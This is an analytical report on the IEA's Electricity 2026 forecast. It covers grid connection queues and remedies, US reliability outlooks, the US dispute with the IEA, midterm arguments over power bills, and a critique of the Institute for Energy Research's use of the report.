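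The IEA estimates that regulators and grid companies could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of advanced-stage projects while they build new lines. More than half of that, 750 to 900 GW, would come from non-firm connection agreements, which let a project connect sooner if it accepts limits at certain times.

These agreements work because companies build grids for peak demand, and much of the capacity sits unused the rest of the year. Suppose a line has room for a new solar farm except during a few hundred sunny hours a year. With a firm connection, the farm has to wait for the grid company to upgrade the line, but with a non-firm connection it can start selling power now and cut its output when the line is full. A data center could also connect sooner by agreeing to use less power, or run on batteries, during the busiest hours. The drawback is that the solar farm loses sales when it cuts its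 output, and its lenders have to estimate how often that will happen.

Since 2012, Texas has let generators connect without waiting for distant grid upgrades, provided they reduce output when lines are congested. A witness told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. The witness was supporting the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act, a bill that would make other grid operators offer a similar service. Texas has its own grid and regulator, so this approach may not explain the whole difference, but it shows that the IEA's largest proposal is workable on an American grid. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has also approved a non-firm service for large users in the Southwest Power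 Pool, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains.

The other 450 to 700 GW would come from getting more out of existing lines. Dynamic line rating is the best-known method. Wires heat up and sag as they carry more current, so operators traditionally set a fixed limit that is safe on a hot, still day. With sensors and weather data they can raise the limit when cold or wind cools the wires. The IEA gives these estimates for the main options:

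| Method | How it works | Added capacity | Share of world's grids where usable | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | Limits follow the weather | 20–30% | 5–15% | 1–2 years |
| Topology optimization | Switching routes power around congested lines | 5–15% | 10–20% | 1–2 years |
| Advanced power-flow control | Devices shift power from full lines to emptier ones | 10–20% | 10–20% | 2–3 years |
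| Storage as a transmission asset | Batteries relieve a line when it is full | 30–40% | 1–5% | 2–3 years |
| Reconductoring | New wires on existing lines carry more current | 50–100% | 1–5% | 3–4 years |
| Voltage uprating | An existing line runs at a higher voltage | 100–200% | 1–5% | 4–7 years |

The gains are modest across the whole network. At the top of both ranges, dynamic line rating would add 30% to the capacity of 15% of the grid, or 4.5% overall. Its value depends on using it where lines are congested. The cheaper methods are also less dependable, since a line rating that rises with the wind falls when the air is still. Voltage uprating provides firm capacity, but a project started now could finish after 2030, and new high-voltage lines take at least seven years.

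The IEA warns against adding up the gains from different technologies, because several of them relieve the same constraint. Its own total of 1,200 to 1,600 GW may have a similar problem. It adds the estimates for non-firm agreements and for technology, which is correct only if the two help different projects. They could overlap, because a generator that relies on weather-dependent line capacity might also need a non-firm agreement. The 1,600 GW figure is best read as a maximum, and reaching it would require regulators in many countries to change their rules.

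The IEA discussed these measures in its press release, directly after the 2,500 GW figure. Electrek reported them but gave only the upper figure, and the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market policy group in Washington, repeated that figure from Electrek. The fullest account was a post on Energy Central, a site for people in the power industry, titled *IEA: The Age of Electricity Has Arrived - and the Grid Must Catch Up* (2026). It gave both component ranges, then promoted a CTC Global conductor for reconductoring lines.

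OilPrice's summary includes the report's warning about the grid but leaves out the remedy. Semafor called grid connections one of the biggest challenges facing "most economies," which is broader than the IEA's "many regions."

### American queues are shrinking

US interconnection queues peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Berkeley Lab counted 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, 10% less than a year earlier, and the decline has continued. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with the lab, gives 1,919 GW for the end of June 2026. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW the same month. The two counts differ by almost 180 GW, probably because they include different requests, so it is safer to follow the trend within one count than to compare one count with another.

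A shorter queue can be good or bad news, depending on why projects leave. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025, by Berkeley Lab's count. Zhang and Talley credit FERC's Order 2023, which raised deposits and made developers prove earlier that they control a site. PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C., and 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, also made an administrative cut in May 2026, removing 43 GW of old requests that had not moved to its new process. S&P Global also points to the early end of federal tax credits for renewables. A solar farm that withdraws because it has lost its subsidy shortens the queue but leaves the country with less power.

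Waiting times are better evidence of progress. Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi. Projects that withdrew did so after a median of 21 months, down from 35 in 2025 and 40 in 2024, so weak projects now delay others for less time. The 2026 figures cover only six months, though, and almost five years is still a long wait for a solar farm that takes one or two years to build.

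Operators are also approving more projects. California, Texas, the Southwest Power Pool and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. In November 2026 FERC approved a MISO plan to speed up its studies of about 125 GW of capacity, which would otherwise have faced delays (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

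By the end of 2025, about 320 GW of US solar and wind projects had a draft or signed connection agreement, more than the nearly 250 GW of renewable capacity that the IEA expects the country to add from 2026 to 2030. If 40% of the 320 GW withdraws, about 190 GW will remain, so the country still needs new approvals. But developers face other obstacles besides getting permission to connect. In PJM, more than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries can now connect, and Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* asks whether developers will manage to build it.

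Active gas requests, by contrast, rose from 247 GW to 305 GW in the first half of 2026. This fits the IEA's forecast that rising American demand will be one of the main causes of growth in gas-fired generation worldwide.

### Can the US grid meet demand?

"Not ready" fairly describes how slowly the United States connects new plants and large customers, but it is too strong a description of the grid's ability to supply existing customers. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the United States and Canada, found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026. Analysts told Larson that this was a reprieve and that data center demand would bring the problem back by 2030.

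NERC's winter assessment, published on 18 November, similarly found that the system was in better shape than before, but that parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could run short of power if extreme weather coincides with constraints on power lines or gas pipelines (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed, and its chief executive, Jim Robb, said that operators would need "everything in their tool kit" (Skinner, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). As a last resort, operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order data centers onto their backup generators.

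New connections won't fix every weakness, because existing plants are also breaking down more. In 2025, the energy lost to unavailable plants rose by 39.8 TWh for coal and 19.1 TWh for gas, according to NERC figures in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026). The federal government's delays to coal plant retirements therefore probably add less security than the plants' rated capacity suggests.

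The most serious American warning concerns PJM. In September, DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, which found that PJM's reliability could start to fail by 2030 if data centers keep growing. In the worst case, PJM would fall short of demand on more than 13 days a year, about 130 times the limit of one day in ten years that grid planners normally aim for.

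That scenario supports Goldman's warning for one large region, but not for "almost all" American grids. The outlook has improved in neighboring MISO because planned generation is growing faster than expected demand, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Reliability*. The forecasts for both regions depend on how many of the queued data centers get built, and NERC has said that delays in connecting them are making demand harder to predict.

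## How did politicians in Washington treat the IEA and its forecasts?

On 17 February 2026, eleven days after the IEA published *Electricity 2026*, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright threatened to take the United States out of the agency. He objected to its work on net-zero emissions, which looks decades ahead, not to its five-year electricity forecast. Meanwhile, Democrats and Republicans blamed each other for rising power bills until the midterm elections on 3 November.

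### Wright's objection to net zero

The IEA has modeled how the energy system could reach net zero by 2050, the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The scenario starts from that target and works backward to the power plants, vehicles and policies needed to meet it, so it is not a forecast.

Wright called the scenario "ridiculous" and said it was "never going to happen" (Le Gentil and Camut, 2026, *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*). He may be right that the world will miss the target, but governments that have adopted the target can still use the scenario to see how far behind they are.

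Wright's stronger argument was that the IEA should concentrate on energy security and stop behaving like a "climate advocacy organization." Energy security was the agency's original purpose, and it took up renewable energy and net-zero goals later, under Fatih Birol, as AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026) recounts. But the change also came from the members, who wanted advice on meeting their Paris climate agreement goals, according to a Reuters story in Offshore Engineer, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). Wright was in effect asking other governments to give up work they had requested.

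The US had threatened to leave the IEA before. Bloomberg Government's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026) quotes Wright as saying that the agency must complete its reforms "for the US to remain a long-term member." The article links the criticism of the IEA to the agency's long-term scenarios, which allow for more active government policies against fossil fuels.

That complaint doesn't fit *Electricity 2026* well, because the report forecasts flat power-sector emissions up to 2030, which doesn't resemble a path to net zero. However, *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight* (Schonhardt, 2026) also quotes Wright objecting to "climate stuff" in the agency's data analysis. Read broadly, that phrase would include the report's chapter on emissions.

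### The ministerial meeting in Paris

Energy ministers from the IEA's member countries, who meet every two years, met in Paris on 18 and 19 February. On the second day, Wright gave the agency what reporters called a one-year deadline, though his own words were less definite. He said the United States would use "all the pressure we have" to get the IEA to drop its net-zero agenda "eventually, in the next year or so", according to Reuters' *US Energy Secretary Wright pressures IEA to quit net zero agenda* (2026). He called net zero by 2050 a "destructive illusion."

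The meeting ended without a joint communiqué for the first time in nine years, according to Bloomberg coverage cited by Carbon Brief, a climate news site. The chair instead issued a summary that did not list climate change among the agency's priorities.

Journalists disagreed about whether the United States had got its way. Giordano (2026) wrote in *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body’s priorities* that the country had removed climate change from the agency's main priorities. E&E News' *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* likewise reported that participants barely mentioned the subject. But Reuters' *Europe Recommits to Net Zero Emissions Despite US Threat to Leave IEA* (2026) described European countries playing down the US threat and restating their commitment to cleaner fuel, the opposite of what Wright had intended.

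Both accounts are defensible. Washington kept climate change off the chair's list. But the ministers issued no communiqué, and a chair's summary is not a joint position, so they did not agree to abandon net zero. They did agree on other business, such as inviting Colombia to join, and the IEA kept publishing emissions figures in its later reports.

Wright repeated his threat on 23 September at a Wall Street Journal event in New York. "We're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave the IEA," he said, adding that he strongly preferred reform. The United States was therefore still a member seven months after the Paris meeting, and his one-year deadline for the agency falls in February 2027. The United States provides about a quarter of the IEA's funding, according to Offshore Engineer. If it left, the other members would have to pay a third more in total to keep the budget the same.

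### Each party's case on power bills

Power prices became a national campaign issue in November 2025, when Democrats Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill won the governor's races in Virginia and New Jersey. Both had campaigned on limiting electricity price increases. But Democrats still had to find their message on energy policy, according to Marshall, Stevenson and Behr (2025) in *Elections set up national battleground over electricity*. Some Republicans wished their own candidates had talked about the cost of living in the same way, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans reckon with energy price backlash in election losses* (2025).

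By early 2026 Senate Democrats were arguing that Republican policies had driven up energy prices, and they met to reinforce that message. E&E News and Politico covered the meeting. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted the party to campaign for cheap clean power and keep its answer on affordability "extremely simple." Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, suggested talking about how the Trump administration's policies affect electric bills.

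In a February memo, the League of Conservation Voters (2026), an environmental group that campaigns in elections, explains the reasoning more fully. The group describes clean energy as a cheaper and faster way to expand supply, and says voters think Republicans are making power less affordable by taking it off the grid. It also advises Democrats to stand up to utilities, because the companies that send the bills "get automatic blame."

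The American Energy Alliance, the advocacy affiliate of the Institute for Energy Research (IER), replied to the senators on 2 February with *Whose Policies Are Increasing Electricity Rates?* (2026), which told Democrats to "look in the mirror." It argues that states have a large say in electricity policy, and that Democrats who run them choose to make power from coal and gas more expensive through carbon pricing and renewable mandates. Its main comparison, taken from IER's report "Blue States, High Rates," is that electricity prices rose 32.4% in blue states and 18.5% in red states from 2014 to 2024.

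The Alliance calls a carbon price "a defensible policy" for someone whose central goal is to reduce carbon dioxide, but says that such a person can't also claim to put affordability first. It gives the example of Spanberger, who won on a promise to restrain prices and shortly afterward wanted Virginia to rejoin the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap-and-trade system for power plants in northeastern states.

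The two sides were largely arguing about different things. Senate Democrats blamed federal policy for recent price increases, while the Alliance blamed state policy for increases over a decade that ended before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Alliance's figures therefore can't show whether his new administration raised anyone's bill. The Democrats' argument was also incomplete, because Trump's policies did not necessarily cause the increases that happened under him. Federal and state policies could also both have raised prices.

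Conservative commentators used the comparison between states as campaign advice. In a January article for the Daily Signal, *Why Red States Are More Affordable Than Blue States*, Stocklin (2026) wrote that affordability had become a Democratic "mantra" while blue states led the nation in driving up electricity and water costs. Stocklin quoted IER president Tom Pyle, who called the idea that wind and solar are cheaper "a total and complete myth" once the cost of backup plants is included.

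In *New Study Shows How GOP Can Win On Affordability Issue*, Blackmon, a columnist who spent 40 years in the oil and gas business, warned Democrats that the issue could backfire on them and predicted that Republicans would win the argument in November if they were "smart about laying out the facts." The column also concedes that average electricity bills rose by 11% in 2025 and that demand from AI data centers drove the increase in rates that year. On that account, state climate laws were not the main reason bills rose, even if they help explain why Californians pay more than Texans.

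*Electricity 2026* came out four days after the Alliance's reply, and each party could use some of its forecasts. Democrats could point to the cut in the forecast for new US renewable capacity, which the IEA attributed to federal policy. That cut would support a warning about future prices better than an accusation about past ones, because plants that developers may fail to build by 2030 can't have raised bills in 2025. Republicans could point to the growth the IEA expects in gas-fired generation, although that growth doesn't show whether renewable mandates raise prices. IER did cite the report in its case against state climate policies.

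### What voters thought before the election

Early polling favored the Democrats. E&E News' *Poll shows Democrats hold edge over Trump in energy cost battle* reported that 37% of adults said Democrats cared more about protecting them from spiking heating and utility bills, while 25% said Republicans did. More than a third chose neither party. The firm Public First surveyed 2,093 people for Politico.

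Many voters blamed utilities instead. *64% of Americans blame utilities for surging power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reported on a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% called utilities "wanting to make money" a major reason for higher home energy costs. Members of both parties considered utilities a primary culprit. This may be why the League's advice about confronting utilities suited Democratic candidates better than a detailed defense of renewable energy.

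A September poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, found little agreement about solutions. Asked what would lower their own energy bills, 21% of voters chose curbing excessive utility profits, 18% ending the war in Iran, 16% a more efficient grid and 11% a ban on data centers. Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026) also has findings that each party could quote:

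- 55% said the country can fight climate change and lower energy costs at the same time, while 26% said that fighting climate change means higher costs. This helps the Democrats' case for cheap clean power.
- 56% preferred keeping energy costs as low as possible when they had to choose between that and fighting climate change. Among Democrats, 40% chose low costs.

In the same poll, 96% of voters said their electricity bill had gone up or stayed the same over the past year. That figure alone doesn't show how many said their bill had gone up.

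By October, 57% of Americans called their utilities unaffordable, up from 45% in February, according to ABC News' *Ahead of midterms, backlash grows over soaring electricity bills* (2026). ABC also found that five of the ten states with the largest increases in electric bills had competitive Senate races. Costs had risen 16% in a year in Maine and 12% in Ohio.

Sources gave different figures for the national increase. The energy news site Heatmap gave one figure for swing districts in October, in *The Battleground Districts Where Electricity Bills Have Surged the Most* (2026), and another for the whole country after the election, in *Where Rising Electricity Prices Showed Up in the Blue Wave* (2026). The League of Conservation Voters' *The Energy Election* (2026) gives a higher national figure.

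| Source | Increase | What rose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, from EIA data | About 5% | Residential electricity costs, nationwide | Past year |
| Heatmap, November | 10% | Average electricity bills, nationwide | Since Trump took office |
| League of Conservation Voters | "As much as 18%" | Utility bills, nationwide | Since Trump took office |
| Heatmap, October | 21% (median) | September bills in competitive Republican-held districts | 2024 to 2026 |

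The first two figures are compatible, since the second covers nearly twice as long a period. The 21% compares bills for a single month in a selected group of districts. A bill depends on how much electricity a household uses as well as on the price, so a hotter September would raise it even at the same price. The League's 18% is hard to reconcile with Heatmap's 10% for the same period, and "as much as" suggests that the League chose the highest available estimate.

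### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress. PBS News' *Voters hand control of Congress to Democrats in sharp rebuke of Trump* (2026) described the result as a widespread repudiation of the president and his party. Two days later, ABC News had Democrats at 54 Senate seats and Republicans at 44, with Alaska and Mississippi still undecided.

The most common explanation was the price of gasoline, not electricity. Heatmap's *Gas Prices Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly everyone, including Trump, pointed to it. In NBC's exit poll, 87% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about gasoline and diesel prices. The Associated Press found that about four in ten voters considered the economy the country's most important issue, about three in ten chose the state of democracy, and most were concerned about gasoline and groceries, according to PBS News'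 *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) reports that three-quarters of voters rated the economy as either not good or poor.

Power bills may have added to this. Heatmap's November analysis, which used price data it compiles with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that congressional seats flipped most often in states where bills had risen fastest. Heatmap said it could not yet claim that the increases influenced voters.

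That caution is justified. The House popular vote swung 15 points toward the Democrats compared with the 2024 presidential result, and a swing that large flips seats that Republicans hold by small margins. If those seats happened to be in states with fast-rising electricity bills, the pattern would appear even if the bills influenced nobody's vote.

Single races are no better as evidence that voters punished Republicans for higher bills. When ABC updated its results on 5 November, Democrats were ahead in Maine and Ohio, which is consistent with this, but they also led by 12 points in the Senate race in Texas, a state the American Energy Alliance had praised for small price increases.

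The vote with the clearest connection to power bills was in Georgia, where voters elect the commissioners who regulate the state's main electric utility. Heatmap's *Democrats Win Control of Georgia’s Energy Regulator* (2026) reports that Democrats, who had won two seats on the commission in 2025, gained a third and took control. Even there, the party had a strong night for other reasons, with Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff winning 59% of the state's vote the same day.

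Utilities were an unusually specific target in this campaign. Adam Hamilton, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Kansas, proposed making companies bid competitively for transmission projects instead of "handing utility companies lucrative contracts." Heatmap's *The Anti-Utility Election* (2026) counted electricity companies among the biggest losers of the midterms. Investors were apparently less worried, since two days after the vote an index of utility shares fell by less than 1% while the S&P 500 lost more than 4%.

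Environmental groups read more into the election result. The League of Conservation Voters called 2026 "the energy election" and said voters had chosen clean energy. *Powering the Midterms* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, made the narrower claim that newly elected governors had presented clean energy, short-term relief and stricter oversight of utilities as parts of the answer to high bills. That claim is easier to support because it describes what candidates said. Voters who elected them may have wanted cheaper power without caring how it was made. Some winning Democrats also offered relief that had little to do with clean energy. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, had called for suspending taxes on gasoline and diesel.

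## How did the Institute for Energy Research use the report, and does the report support it?

In its article on *Electricity 2026*, the Institute for Energy Research (IER) begins with the IEA's forecast of world demand and ends by blaming Democratic states' climate policies for high American power bills. The IEA's figures support the first part of that argument and some of what IER writes about Europe, but not the conclusion about American states, which comes from IER's own research.

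### IER and its donors

IER grew out of an earlier Texas organization in 1989. It describes its positions as "free market, classical liberal, or libertarian" and wants buyers and sellers to choose between energy sources without government subsidies or penalties.

The American Energy Alliance describes itself as IER's "independent grassroots affiliate." Donations to IER, a charity, are tax-deductible, while the Alliance is a type of nonprofit that US law leaves freer to lobby and campaign. Tom Pyle runs both, according to *Institute for Energy Research / American Energy Alliance*, a profile by the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that opposes their work. The Alliance therefore isn't citing an independent source when it cites IER.

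IER says on its *Who We Are* page that all its money comes from individuals, foundations and corporations, and that it accepts none from governments. Its donors have included ExxonMobil, the coal company Peabody Energy and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main trade association, according to the database InfluenceWatch. The conservative Capital Research Center runs InfluenceWatch, so the list is not just an accusation by IER's opponents. DeSmog, a site that tracks opponents of climate policy, adds Koch family foundations in its profile *Institute for Energy Research (IER)* and notes that Pyle used to lobby for Koch Industries.

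The amounts are harder to establish. DeSmog's older article *Institute for Energy Research Admits It Was Behind Anti-Wind Study* puts ExxonMobil's gifts since 1998 at $307,000, which is too old a figure to show who paid for IER's work in 2026. IER says it is "beholden to no particular energy, industry, or company." MasterResource, the blog of IER's founder, Robert Bradley, has disputed the accounts of IER on Wikipedia and SourceWatch. Coal and oil companies would benefit if states dropped their climate laws, which is a good reason to check IER's figures but doesn't make them wrong.

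IER had used an IEA forecast at least once before. In a 2025 article on the US government's energy outlook, it cited an IEA projection that the world's grids must double in capacity within 17 years to accommodate wind and solar power, and argued from this that American electricity prices were unlikely to fall. Unlike Energy Secretary Chris Wright, IER treated the agency's numbers as reliable, and it drew its own conclusions from them.

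### The argument in six steps

IER probably published its article on *Electricity 2026* after 10 February, because its sentence about grid connections closely follows one that Semafor published that day, including the phrase "most economies." The article does not mention the war in the Middle East, which began in late February. This suggests a date before March, though IER may have chosen to leave the war out.

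The argument mixes the IEA's findings with IER's own claims, and a reader can't always tell where one stops and the other starts.

| Step in the argument | Who makes the claim | What the IEA has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity demand will grow by more than 3.5% a year | IEA | Its main forecast |
| Over 2,500 GW of projects are waiting to connect to grids | IEA, through Electrek | Its own count |
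| In many cases the queues consist of wind and solar, which add very little at peak | IER | Renewables are about two-thirds of the total |
| Household prices in many countries have outpaced incomes since 2019 | IEA | Figures for the United States and Europe |
| Power costs are highest in Western countries that promote green technology, because of their policies | IER | Some evidence from Europe |
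| Blue states' policies have made household electricity costs "skyrocket" | IER | Large increases in three blue states, with no cause given |

IER is mostly right about what is in the queues. Batteries International's *Grid connection queues 'chokepoint for BESS' says IEA* (2026) reports IEA figures of at least 1,700 GW of renewable projects at an advanced stage and more than 600 GW of batteries. But the American queue also includes many gas plants.

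The claim about peak demand is weaker. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening, when many grids are under the most strain, but they produce a lot on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners are running. IER also leaves the 600 GW of batteries out of this part of its argument, though it later explains that batteries can store surplus power for use during shortages. With those batteries, the projects in the queue can do more at peak than solar farms alone. To support its claim, IER could have cited the IEA's statement in the executive summary that conventional power plants are still the main source of flexibility, meaning the ability to raise or cut output as demand changes.

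### What IER added to Electrek's account

Electrek, which covers clean energy, was an unlikely source for IER. IER credits it twice, for the size of the queues and for the risks to grid security, but seems to have borrowed more. The IEA lists the places with fast battery growth alphabetically, from California to the United Kingdom. Electrek moved Texas up to second, and IER uses Electrek's order.

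IER also quotes the IEA's Keisuke Sadamori, whose statement is in the press release. Everything else the article attributes to the agency was available in the press release, Electrek or Semafor. IER could have written the article without reading the report's chapter on prices, which bears most directly on IER's conclusion.

IER's changes to Electrek's account all cast batteries and electrification in a worse light. Electrek wrote that battery storage was "already helping with flexibility," while IER called the same batteries "expensive," using the word three times within a few sentences. Electrek reported that wealthy countries' electricity demand was growing again after about 15 flat years. IER attributed the growth to data centers and to electrification "pushed by their political leaders." The IEA lists factories, electric vehicles and data centers among the causes in those countries, and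 doesn't attribute the growth to political pressure in that passage.

The most important change concerns industry. The IEA wrote that differences in electricity prices between regions were "adding competitive pressures," most of all for industries that use a lot of power. Electrek put it more vividly, writing that high costs were "squeezing businesses and energy-intensive industries." IER then wrote that high costs were "forcing" such industries to move offshore, and in its list of key takeaways it added "mainly due to government policies." The preceding takeaways report IEA forecasts, so many readers will assume the IEA said this too.

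The closest the IEA comes to the offshoring claim is citing a European Central Bank estimate that a permanent 10% rise in electricity prices could reduce employment in energy-intensive industries by 2%, with southern Germany, the Ruhr and northern Italy among the areas affected. The estimate is for a hypothetical increase, and jobs can disappear without a factory moving abroad. The claim fits the United States particularly badly, because the IEA expects industry there to use more electricity as companies bring production back.

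IER's account of China also needs correcting. It writes that China is still using coal to power its economy and added 80 to 100 GW of coal-fired capacity in 2025, and it contrasts this with reports about the country's "green energy." But according to the IEA, China burned less coal for power that year, and the agency forecasts that coal-fired output will decline slightly by 2030. Both can be true because a country can build coal plants while running its fleet for fewer hours, and emissions and fuel costs depend on those hours.

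### Is battery storage expensive?

IER supports the word "expensive" with a figure from the EIA. IER puts the levelized cost of battery storage at $126 per megawatt-hour, double that of a new combined-cycle gas plant and four times that of new solar panels. A levelized cost spreads the expense of building and operating a plant over the electricity it delivers during its life. A megawatt-hour is a thousand kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in five weeks.

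The figure is accurate. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) lists storage at $126.20, and both of IER's ratios are correct to within a few percent. EIA published new estimates in April 2026 in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026).

| Cost per megawatt-hour | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
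| Gas peaking plant | $133.88 | $172.57 |
| Battery storage | $126.20 | $152.61 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | $64.55 | $77.46 |
| Solar with batteries | $53.44 | $94.20 |
| Solar | $31.86 | $58.33 |
| Onshore wind | $29.58 | $56.75 |

IER compared batteries with combined-cycle gas plants, which is an odd choice because a combined-cycle plant can run day and night, while a battery delivers power for a few hours when demand is highest. A battery's job is more like that of a gas peaker, a simple turbine that operators start when demand is high. The EIA puts batteries and peakers in the same category, and batteries are the cheaper of the two in both editions.

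IER's ratios also complicate its argument. If storage costs twice as much as gas and four times as much as solar, then solar costs half as much as gas. A reader who accepts the $126 figure should therefore expect power to be cheaper in a state that builds solar farms than in one that builds gas plants, unless the figures leave something out.

IER argues that levelized cost estimates leave out the cost of backup. In a 2025 article about similar estimates by the investment bank Lazard, it said that a grid with wind and solar farms also needs gas plants, coal plants or batteries for the hours when the farms produce little, so customers end up "paying twice." The EIA partly agrees. It warns that comparing levelized costs directly is misleading, and it also estimates each technology's value to the grid, which tends to be lower for wind and solar because they contribute less when capacity is scarce.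 In the 2026 edition, for example, solar costs about the same as onshore wind, but the EIA expects developers to add almost no solar capacity in 2031 beyond what they have already planned.

"Paying twice" still overstates the cost. Customers may have to pay to build both a solar farm and a gas plant, but the gas plant burns no fuel while idle. The cost of backup depends on how many plants the region already has and how much solar it is adding, and IER doesn't estimate that cost.

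IER's second objection was to the EIA's cost estimate for gas. Under a 2024 federal rule, new combined-cycle plants without carbon capture can't run at more than 40% of their capacity from 2032, which raises the construction cost per unit of electricity. IER pointed out that such plants can run at 87%. The objection was sound. In the 2026 edition, the EIA also calculates the cost without the rule, and gas then falls from $77.46 to $55.51, slightly below solar and wind. Solar had become much more expensive in the meantime, probably in large part because Congress had voted to phase out its tax credits. The newer numbers would support IER's case better than the ones it used.

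The storage figure comes from the EIA's outlook, which IER dismissed in 2025, writing that it "appears to be a political document" in support of a green transition. It is fair to quote opponents' numbers against them, but IER quoted the high cost of batteries and left out the low cost of solar in the same list.

Other estimates of battery costs are far lower. The research firm BloombergNEF put the benchmark cost of a four-hour battery project at $78 per megawatt-hour, 27% less than a year earlier, and combined-cycle gas at a record $102, according to Energy Central's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows*. By those figures, batteries are cheaper than gas, the reverse of IER's ranking. The two sets of figures rest on different assumptions, so the gap doesn't prove the EIA wrong, but whether IER's adjective fits depends heavily on the source. The IEA wrote in its executive summary that battery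 costs "continue to fall."

IER's own figures for China suggest this. It reports that China plans to expand its battery storage from 73.8 GW at the end of 2024 to 180 GW by the end of 2027, with an investment of $35.2 billion. If the money covers all of that growth, each added kilowatt costs about $330. IER's 2025 article gives $824 per kilowatt for an American combined-cycle gas plant. The two aren't equivalent, because a battery, unlike a gas plant, runs down after a few hours, but $330 per kilowatt is weak evidence that batteries are expensive.

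### Household prices and incomes

IER's statement that household prices in many countries have risen faster than incomes is an IEA finding. *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, the IEA's chapter on prices, gives the figures, which show a much smaller problem in the United States than in Europe.

| Change from 2019 to 2024 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity price | 26% | 36% |
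| Net earnings of a couple with two jobs and two children | 23% | 25% |
| General prices | 23% | 22% |
| Household electricity price after inflation | 2.4% | 11.5% |

The last row follows from the others. American electricity prices rose by 26% while prices in general rose by 23%, so the real increase was about 2.4% (1.26 / 1.23 ≈ 1.024). For a household with a monthly bill of $150 in 2024, the real increase over five years is around $3.50 a month. The rest of the increase is ordinary inflation, which state climate policies can't explain.

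A separate study by Berkeley Lab reached a similar result. It found that, after inflation, average US retail electricity prices were 3% above their 2019 level and 6% below their 2010 level, Utility Dive reported. Household electricity prices rose faster than inflation but more slowly than household natural gas prices.

Electricity's share of total household spending also fell slightly in the United States between 2019 and 2024, according to the IEA, while it rose in Britain, Korea and many EU countries. The US figure is a national average, and the agency notes that higher prices usually hurt poorer households most. A family whose pay rose by less than 23% is worse off than the table suggests.

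Household prices rose by another 5% in 2025, to an average of $174 per megawatt-hour, or 17.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. That was about the same yearly pace as before, but general inflation had slowed, so more of the increase was above inflation. IER could reasonably say that American households had a growing problem, but it can't infer the size of that problem from a statement about "many countries," some of which had much larger increases.

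IER has been more careful about inflation elsewhere. In its 2025 article on the EIA's outlook, it wrote that household electricity prices had risen 25% under President Biden and conceded that "a good portion" of the increase was due to inflation.

### Natural gas and wholesale prices

US wholesale electricity, which suppliers buy from generators, cost about $50 per megawatt-hour in 2025, around 30% more than in 2024. The IEA attributes the increase to a rise of about 56% in the main US benchmark price for natural gas and to a colder winter, which added to demand. Gas plants often set the market price because they are the last ones that operators need to call on. When their fuel costs more, every generator selling in that hour, including wind farms and nuclear plants, receives a higher price.

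By a rough calculation, higher wholesale costs could account for the whole increase in household prices in 2025. Wholesale power rose 30% to $50 per megawatt-hour, an increase of about $11 or $12, while household prices rose by about $8. However, suppliers often pass wholesale costs on late, and many utilities own power plants instead of buying at market prices. IER's article doesn't mention the price of gas.

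Evidence from other countries is mixed. Wholesale prices fell by about 20% in Australia, where renewable output grew and new batteries limited price spikes during peak hours. They fell slightly in Japan, where nuclear and renewable generation offset somewhat more expensive gas. But they rose by 20% in dollar terms in Germany, partly because weak wind forced the country to burn more gas and coal. Weak wind in early 2025 also raised prices in Britain. The German and British cases support IER's point about intermittency, since a country that depends on wind has to buy more fuel in a calm year. They also suggest that German power would cost more in an ordinary year without the country's wind farms.

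The IEA's *Household Energy Affordability* (2026) makes the same two-sided point about household bills. According to the report, renewables tend to lower wholesale prices because they have no fuel costs, but customers must still pay to build them, and wind and solar may add costs for balancing the grid. Whether bills rise or fall depends on which effect is larger, but IER mentions only the costs.

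### Europe is IER's best evidence

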